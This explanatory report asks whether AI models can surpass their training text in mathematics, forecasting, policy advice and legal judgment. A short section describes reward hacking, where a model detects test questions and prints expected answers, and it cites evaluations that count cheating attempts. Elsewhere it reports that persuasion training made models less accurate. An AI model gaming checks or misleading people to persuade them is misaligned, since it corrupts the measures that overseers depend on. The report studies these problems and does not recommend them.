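The figure of 2 out of 68 was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a large release by OpenAI.

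### OpenAI's manuscripts and later results

That release came on October 6, 2026. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

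*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. The most striking of these proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. The function's zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. An outside programmer has replicated the Lean check, and the formal statement is only nine lines long, so a mistake in it would be easier to spot.

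A claimed answer to another famous problem, whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, is less secure. It depends on two other manuscripts from the same release that were also unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts on October 7 because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

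Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which were still more than half of the total at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

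Two other results concern Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always give well-behaved solutions. The institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and still subject to review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. It is also disputed how much of the solution was the model's own, because two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed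 their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on November 10 after checking that the formal statement matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

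| Result | What Lean has checked | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems in Epoch's attempts | All five proofs or disproofs | How much mathematicians will learn from them |
| Navier–Stokes | A proof that Hansen thinks solves the problem | The written proof and the Clay Institute's decision |
| Manuscripts of October 6 | About 42 percent of the main results | The other results, and whether some formal statements match the original problems |
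| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | A proof whose statement five physicists compared with the problem | The unpublished written proof |

OpenAI announced two more results on the same day as the Yang–Mills proof. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to rotate a needle, from three dimensions to any number. The other disproves a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's work on both so experts could begin to assess it.

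In December, outside researchers found that one of OpenAI's proofs also solved a harder problem about the size of logical circuits, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report. The model had not been asked to solve that problem, and it took people to recognize the solution in its output.

These systems have produced correct proofs that nobody had written down, but they relied heavily on what people had written. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models had a long time to work and, in Epoch's test, could run Lean as they worked. Proofs also need no measurements of the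 world, but a model can't work out how often the imaginary city's river floods without them, however good it is at mathematics.

### Meeting the score without meeting its purpose

Training strengthens whatever the checker rewards, including ways of passing the check that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model writes a program that solves a problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and a program that detects the test questions and prints the expected answers in 1 of every 1,000. Both programs pass all the tests. About ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are therefore hacks, so training mostly teaches the model to hack.

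Unlike a random mistake by the checker, a loophole works every time. Once the model uses it regularly, the score no longer shows whether the model is getting better at the task. More training raises the score further without correcting the problem.

The same problem affects measurements of finished models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length is called the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

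Tests in mathematics also need safeguards, because a model could submit a proof of an easier statement or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Epoch's test therefore used a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement from permitted axioms. The model worked in a separate environment, so it couldn't tamper with the checker.

Comparator can't check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to check that each formal statement matched the intended question and judge whether the result mattered.

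Policy goals are much harder to state exactly. A city that wants fewer flooded homes might score plans by how much they reduce flood insurance claims. A plan that made claims difficult to file would then score well even if just as many homes flooded. Counting flooded homes directly would be better, but a plan could still reduce that number by demolishing cheap housing.

### What experience could add

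Silver and Sutton accept that a badly chosen reward can mislead a system, but they still prefer to base rewards on measured consequences rather than on what human raters expect.

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated around 100 million more by trying proofs and having a computer check them. Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to the physical world. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months, and a tutor could learn from exam results. They imagine systems that learn continuously over years, so that an action can be worthwhile even if its benefits arrive late.

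They propose letting people adjust badly chosen rewards. A user would give a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a second neural network would decide which measurements to reward. If the user was unhappy with the results, that network would choose different measurements. Human judgment would still guide the training, but people would be judging actual results. This works best when the user experiences the consequences, which officials often don't, because their decisions affect other people.

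How much a model can learn this way depends partly on how fast its checker is. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in its first three days of training, while a city might build one flood wall in thirty years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from the physical world takes time, and regard this as a natural brake on AI progress. A simulated city or a set of forecasting questions would give faster feedback, but someone would have to establish that it was accurate.

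Even real results can be misleading. At the true rate of 1 in 30 a year, the city has a 36 percent chance of going thirty years without a flood at the town hall, compared with 74 percent at the rate in its reports. Thirty dry years would therefore make the wrong rate look about twice as credible, relative to the true one, as it did before. Counting disasters is a slow way to learn how often rare ones happen. A model could learn much more from river levels recorded every year, provided that it could use them properly.

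People also have to agree on what the checker should measure. In Go, both players accept the rule that decides the winner, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. The council does not agree on whether the flood wall should start at the port or the old quarter. It could learn from experience how many home basements and warehouses each plan keeps dry, but someone has to decide how to weigh homes against warehouses before those results can be used to train a model to choose between the plans.

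## Forecasting effects and recommending policy

A council considering a flood wall needs a forecast of its effects and a recommendation on whether to build it. Researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, so they can compare models with people without first deciding whose documents are right. Recommendations are harder to score, and most existing tests score them by how closely they match something an official or scientist wrote.

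### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that the river will pass its warning level before April. If it does, the model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

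If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first comes from randomness in the outcome, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. When the true probability is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent averages 0.21 and one who says 90 percent averages 0.25. In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by repeating what its sources say, but repeating them improves its Brier score only if they are right.

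### Models against superforecasters

The human benchmark is superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. The test has two types of questions, according to Epoch AI. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic and conflict databases, while "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events.

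In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models already forecast better than the typical member of the public. Their scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap with superforecasters in about fifteen months.

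By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. This matters because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favor anyone who can look up many numbers quickly.

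Cassi's system and the superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable, but one could still be more accurate than the other. The comparison gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference of that size would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are therefore being compared with superforecasters' performance at one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute lists the same limitation as a caveat.

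The forecasting platform Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same new questions each season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its best forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027. Bots trailed the Pros by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten Pros by only 0.26 points that summer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, which fits the earlier evidence that a vote is less accurate when weak members count as much as strong ones.

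On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, cautions that recent tournament successes are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

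These systems have clearly caught up with very good human forecasters on some kinds of question. It is less clear how much of this comes from correcting what they read in training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that also matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, calls the search for information arguably the most important part of a good forecasting system. One system discussed in *Telling the Future* read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. A person could have done the same work, but far more slowly. These systems therefore exceed their training text partly by reading other sources.

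### Remembered answers and copied prices

Researchers can get results faster by asking about events that have already happened, but text from 2026 in a model's training data may reveal whether a river flooded in 2025. Even if the model's training ended before the flood, a web search may return an article written after it. *AI forecasting in 2026* says that several papers claiming that models beat superforecasters tested them on past events, that many of these papers acknowledge such leaks, and that their results aren't conclusive. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes the precaution of separating questions about events before the end of the model's training from questions about later events. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

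A system can also score well by copying the forecasts of a good crowd, but that score doesn't measure the system's own judgment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when ForecastBench's organizers included market forecasts in the prompt, GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions.

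A better test is whether a model improves on the market price it is given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post that publishes its method, checked this for the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the market price and none did reliably better. Around 26 of the 527 could pass a test at the 5 percent level by luck, so Dominus set a stricter standard. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. By this measure, neither the best AI nor the best people had clearly added to what the crowd already knew.

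### When a policy breaks the trend

Most of the ForecastBench questions settled so far concern the near future. Policies can take years to work, and they often aim to stop a trend from continuing.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models can be worse at forecasting a change in trend. In one experiment, they gave 27 models the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic, during which infections grew exponentially. A public-health intervention then made infections fall. The models had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead, giving a range of values as well as a middle estimate. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models tended to do worse. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

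The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further. As capability increased, the low estimates barely changed, but the high estimates became enormous. The same happened with real data on COVID-19 cases, hyperinflation and American house prices before the crash. On measles records from 1928 to 1962, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse at sixteen and twenty weeks. Forecasts for influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

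Telling the models what the numbers measured helped in some cases. For COVID-19, it restored the advantage of the more capable models, though a model given the country and starting date may reproduce the outcome from its training data. For hyperinflation, it made no difference. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

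A Brier score can miss this kind of failure. Suppose two models are each 95 percent sure that there will be more than 1,000 measles cases. The first gives a plausible maximum of 5,000 and the second gives 500,000, and the actual number is 2,000. Both get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, although a health department that prepared for the second forecast would waste a lot of money. Merrill and colleagues therefore also used a score that, in effect, applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the scores. On questions about a strategy game, more capable models did better by the ordinary Brier score but worse by this one at long range.

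The Brier score is also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. For the imaginary city's flood, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 when the true chance is 1 in 30 adds only (1/30 − 1/100)², or about 0.0005, to the expected yearly score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was almost forty times as large. A model could therefore match the best forecasters' Brier score and still underestimate the flood risk enough to recommend a wall that is too low.

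### Predicting an effect

The council wants to know what difference the wall would make, which even an accurate forecast may not show. Imagine 100 cities, 50 on dangerous rivers and 50 on calm ones. Forty of the cities on dangerous rivers have walls, compared with ten of those on calm rivers. A wall halves the chance of a serious flood within ten years, from 40 to 20 percent on a dangerous river and from 4 to 2 percent on a calm one.

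- Among the 50 cities with walls, the chance of a flood is (40 × 20% + 10 × 2%) / 50, or 16.4 percent.
- Among the 50 without walls, it is (10 × 40% + 40 × 4%) / 50, or 11.2 percent.

A forecaster who learns only that a city has a flood wall should predict more floods there, even though every wall reduces flooding, because cities on flood-prone rivers are more likely to build walls. We can see the benefit by comparing cities with and without walls on the same kind of river.

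Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a city will flood; conditional questions, such as how likely a flood is if the city builds a wall; and causal questions, such as what the wall itself would change. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters.

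Models could forecast outcomes for many combinations of circumstances, such as each type of river with and without a wall, which would take people too long. But nobody can check the forecast for the option the city didn't choose. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This gives them known correct answers to causal questions, at least in the game.

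Randomized experiments can be used to check a model's predictions of how people will respond to an intervention. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as those of human forecasters, and were equally accurate for unpublished studies that it couldn't have read. This is some of the best evidence that a model can predict the effect of an intervention whose results it hasn't seen. However, the experiments mostly measured what people said after reading a short text, which is much easier to predict than what they would do over several years under a new flood grant.

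### Recommendations compared with human documents

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write recommendations from the findings of official reports. The study used 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Two people extracted each recommendation and the evidence for it. GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and a small Llama model then wrote their own recommendations from that evidence.

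Subject experts rated GPT-4o's recommendations on a scale of 1 to 3. Without an example to follow, it scored between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence and between 2.46 and 2.55 for agreement with the human recommendation. The experts thought an agency could put about 60 percent of its recommendations into practice.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lower agreement score shows that models can offer a different perspective. It could equally mean that the models' recommendations missed the point, because a recommendation that differs from the human one may be better or worse. The experts' other ratings depend less on the human text, but the study doesn't report them for the human recommendations. The model did well if experts would call only 40 percent of the human recommendations actionable, but badly if they would call 90 percent actionable. Edwards and colleagues also say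 that the process of writing such recommendations often produces bad ones.

The researchers also had each model score the recommendations for agreement with the human versions. They report that the GPT and Cohere evaluators gave higher scores to their own model's output, which suggests bias. Their detailed scores support this less clearly. Averaged over the three sets of reports, all three evaluators ranked GPT-4o first when the models wrote without an example and Cohere's model first when they had one. The GPT and Cohere evaluators may therefore have ranked their own model first only when its output was closest to the human versions. Other research has found that models favor their own text, so an independent evaluator is still a sensible precaution. None of the automatic scores agreed closely with the experts.

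*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a related task, turning a scientific paper into a short brief for policymakers. It used 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief. Common failings included leaving out key findings, inventing numbers and making vague recommendations. To score the writing tasks, another model compared each text with the authors' own brief. These reference briefs weren't entirely human, because the researchers had a model write sections missing from 20 of them.

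Wu and colleagues then trained three models on 639 further pairs of papers and policy documents. After training, a 27-billion-parameter model outscored the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A model had first revised the training documents to match the tone and structure of three expert briefs from the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning how such briefs usually look. In other benchmark tasks, models judge whether a claim is consistent with a scientific paper. These tasks provide better evidence of accuracy because the paper can contradict a badly written brief.

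*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third test, which contains about 21,000 questions based on Chinese and American government policies. Some are about facts such as dates, some about the interests behind a policy, and some about how to apply a policy to a case. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 11 models, averaged 66 percent, with about 60 percent on the factual questions and 74 percent on the applied ones. The models were better at applying rules than at remembering them, which is another reason to supply the documents when asking for advice.

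The human comparison in this study came from 12 university students without policy expertise, so it doesn't show how the models compare with officials.

| Test | What the model's answer is compared with | What a perfect score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues, agreement score | The recommendation in the official report | The model recommended what the report's writers did |
| Wu and colleagues, writing tasks | Mostly a brief by the scientists who wrote the paper | The model wrote an equivalent brief |
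| Bao and colleagues | Answers based on the policy documents | The model knew and applied the documents correctly |

A high score on any of these tests would show that a model is useful, since few people can read hundreds of reports. But it can't show that the model's answer is better than the human one, because the model loses points wherever the two differ. If the reference answer came from the city's reports, a model that corrected the flood frequency to 1 in 30 would lose points.

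### Blind comparisons and persuasion

A fairer test gives experts a model's work and a person's work on the same task without saying which is which. In 2025, OpenAI did this for 44 occupations in a study called GDPval. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in just under half of the comparisons. Later that year, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for its own GPT-5.2. The occupations included compliance officer and social worker, but not policy analyst.

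Field trials of AI in government have mostly measured things other than the quality of advice. For example, in a British trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average.

A model could win even a blind comparison by being more convincing, whether or not its advice was better. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A canvasser who argues well can raise large donations even for a charity that spends the money badly.

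An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants and checked the models' factual claims. Post-training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by as much as 27 percent. Models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information.

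Councils have particular trouble judging a model's policy advice because their members can't check every figure in a long report. If a model gives twenty reasons for building a flood wall and three are false, its report may still look more thorough than an engineer's report with five sound reasons. A council's vote for the wall wouldn't show that the advice was good, but the council could ask a separate reviewer to check each claim.

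### Policies learned in simulations

Researchers can try a policy in a simulation and score the result instead of comparing the policy with a document. Two projects published in 2022 demonstrated this approach.

The AI Economist, by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard University, designed income taxes. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. They differed in skill, and each learned by trial and error how to earn more without working too hard. A planner set the tax rates and shared the revenue equally. It also learned by trial and error, as the workers adapted to its taxes.

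In the best-known version, the planner maximized

equality × productivity,

where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If a tax lowers total income from 1,000 to 900 but raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6, the planner's score rises from 500 to 540.

The planner's learned taxes outperformed an untaxed market, a version of the US federal income tax and a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The researchers scored each system by multiplying equality by productivity, and an early version of the study reported a 16 percent improvement over the Saez formula. The learned taxes still scored higher even though the simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner needed no policy documents, but the result depends on the choice of score and on how closely the simulated workers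 resemble people.

Democratic AI, by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, studied real people and let them judge the outcome. Four players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund then grew, and a rule divided it among them.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5 to a shared fund, while three others have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund of 11 coins grows by 60 percent to 17.6. Human traditions include several ways to divide it.

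| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own money contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like the people they had observed. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule for dividing the fund that would win the simulated players' votes, and tested it on new people. The rule accounted for how much each player started with and gave little to those who kept most of their money. A majority preferred it to the human-designed alternatives, and players also preferred it to human referees who had practiced dividing the fund.

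A system trained on results produced a rule that people preferred to established human ones. The finding applies to a short game in which players could see what everyone contributed. A majority can also vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, and training on votes would reinforce that rule.

In 2025, Koster and colleagues extended the approach to a shared resource that runs out if people take from it without giving back. They used reinforcement learning to find a way of allocating it that kept people contributing, partly by temporarily giving less to those who didn't. By studying this method, the researchers designed a simpler rule that they could explain and that players preferred. People can therefore learn useful policy ideas from a trained system.

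Another 2025 successor, the LLM Economist, replaced the simulated workers with language models playing people whose incomes and backgrounds followed US census data. Its planner, also a language model, found taxes that scored higher on overall welfare than those from the Saez formula. Such workers can respond to a policy in more varied ways than simple programs. But their behavior comes from human text, so if that text is wrong about how people react to taxes, the simulation will be too, and the planner will adapt to the mistake.

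### Why real policy gives weak feedback

Real results would be a better guide than a simulation, but a flood wall's benefits may take decades to appear. By then, the people who recommended it will have left their jobs and the model they used will be obsolete.

A city also can't observe what would have happened without the policy. Suppose flood damage falls by 20 percent after the city introduces its grants, but also falls by 15 percent in a neighboring town without grants, perhaps because of drier weather. The grants may then account for only about five percentage points of the city's decline. That estimate is valid only if damage in the two places would have changed in the same way without the grants.

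Conditions also change. A grant that worked when most residents owned their homes may fail when most of them rent, and a warmer climate can make thirty years of river records misleading. Forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past, which works badly when conditions have changed. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

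Governments and researchers don't report every failure. Imagine that 40 cities try a useless program and that, by luck, half of them see improvement. If cities publish 80 percent of the apparent successes and 20 percent of the failures, the record contains 16 successes and 4 failures. A model trained on that record would predict that the program works four times out of five, and a majority vote among the reports would also favor the program.

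In 2022, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared the effects of "nudges" reported in academic journals with those in the complete records of two large organizations that test nudges for American governments. Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder letter, that encourage people to do something. They raised the share of people who did it by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the organizations' records. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication. A model trained only on the journals would therefore predict about six times the effect that the organizations found, even if every published paper reported its own results correctly.

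Some policies can still produce good evidence. If more households apply for flood-proofing grants than the city can fund, it can choose among equally eligible applicants by lottery, then compare damage between those who received grants and those who didn't after the next heavy rain. It would have to decide in advance what to measure, and publish the result whether or not the grants reduced damage. The city can't run the same experiment with a single wall around the whole city, so the council would know much less about the wall, its most expensive decision, than about the grants.

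## Applying law and judging values

Engineers could eventually measure how much flood damage a wall prevented, but no measurement shows whether a court should be more lenient toward a sympathetic defendant, or whether the city should protect the port before the old quarter. People disagree about what would make an answer to such questions better, so anyone who claims that a model improves on its sources must first choose a standard.

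### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. It was a simulated appeal before the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the judge had to decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The case came in four versions, because the researchers varied two things:

- whether the case file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, in ways that had no legal relevance
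- whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning an earlier ruling on the same point of law.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave each judge 55 minutes. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. The study had few judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the precedent was deliberately weak.

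GPT-4o did the opposite. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character didn't, as with law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but still treated them as legally irrelevant.

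GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges, but Posner and Saran don't conclude that it was a better judge. Most people would agree that the students it resembled weren't qualified to be judges. Posner and Saran had Claude draft a summary of their study, published as *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. The draft suggested using AI in cases that call for strict application of rules, and they added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

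The comparison with students counts against the model only if judges learn from experience when to depart from a rule, and the experiment can't distinguish such learning from ordinary favoritism. The judges didn't mention the defendant's character, which fits either explanation. They may have known that the law didn't let them cite it, or they may not have noticed its influence.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

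Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more routine problem. When people from one state have a car accident in another, a court has to decide which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide such a case. They varied three things, which made eight versions:

1. The court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Here that was the state where both parties lived.
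2. The accident happened in Kansas or in Nebraska.
3. The more sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.

Suppose two drivers from Nebraska collide in Kansas. A Wyoming court should apply Kansas law, and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. In legal terms, Wyoming's test is a rule, which leaves little room for judgment, and South Dakota's is a more flexible standard.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, according to Developpez.com's *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the fullest press account. The table also includes scores for the judges and other models from Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*.

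| Who decided | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges weren't choosing at random, even though 52 percent is about what chance would produce with two states to choose from. In a summary of their study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) explain that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to use the law of the place of the accident instead. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In the present experiment, sympathy for one party had no detectable effect on the judges or on GPT-5, so the war-crimes result may not hold for judges in general.

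The models that scored 50 percent may also have applied the same rule every time. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case.

Some of the judges' departures from the law may not be mistakes. According to Sud.ua, the researchers point out that a standard gives judges some discretion to consider the consequences of a decision. That discretion is a weaker defense for the judges who failed to follow Wyoming's rule. The study's design also makes it hard to tell whether a judge followed Wyoming's test because it is a clear rule or because she prefers the law it selects.

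Each judge decided only one version of the case, and about half of them did exactly as well as GPT-5. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 beat the typical judge, but it can't show that it beat the best one. GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of the judges' study, but that can't fully explain its score, because GPT-4.1's training data could have included them too.

### What judges write and what they do

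The inheritance argument predicts that a model will copy the habits of the people who wrote its training text, but GPT-5 didn't copy the judges'. Posner and Saran think this is because judges don't always give their real reasons in their opinions, and textbooks describe an idealized system in which judges follow the law and never make it. A model trained on these texts learns what Posner calls the "official story" of law, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture he gave in April 2026.

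The war-crimes experiment supports this explanation. If opinions never mention that a defendant seemed likable, a model that predicts opinions has little chance to learn that likability mattered. By the formal standard, the judges wrote better than they behaved, and a model could beat them by acting on what they wrote. But people who think judges are right to show mercy would say that the opinions leave out a relevant consideration, and that the model misses it as a result.

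Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law. Their published summary attributes GPT-4o's formalism, its strict attachment to legal rules, to the model's architecture. The later experiment makes this unlikely, because GPT-4.1, another OpenAI language model, followed the law only half the time.

Posner still doubts that models will replace judges. A model can write a plausible legal argument that isn't what produced its decision, though the judges in the war-crimes study arguably had the same fault. Of the closest cases, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He also thinks that courts depend on complex institutions that would be hard to reproduce.

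### Law and justice in 50,000 decisions

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir (2026) directly tested whether models can weigh a rule against the fairness of its result. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short case descriptions and included about 50,000 decisions in all.

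When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People balanced law and justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

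Suppose a family in the imaginary city applies for a grant, but their ground floor is two centimeters above the height limit in the 2014 ordinance, and a child who uses a wheelchair sleeps there. A model would refuse the grant if told to apply the ordinance and award it if told to be fair. A good official would ask what the height limit is for, how many other families are just above it, and whether the city could afford to give them all grants.

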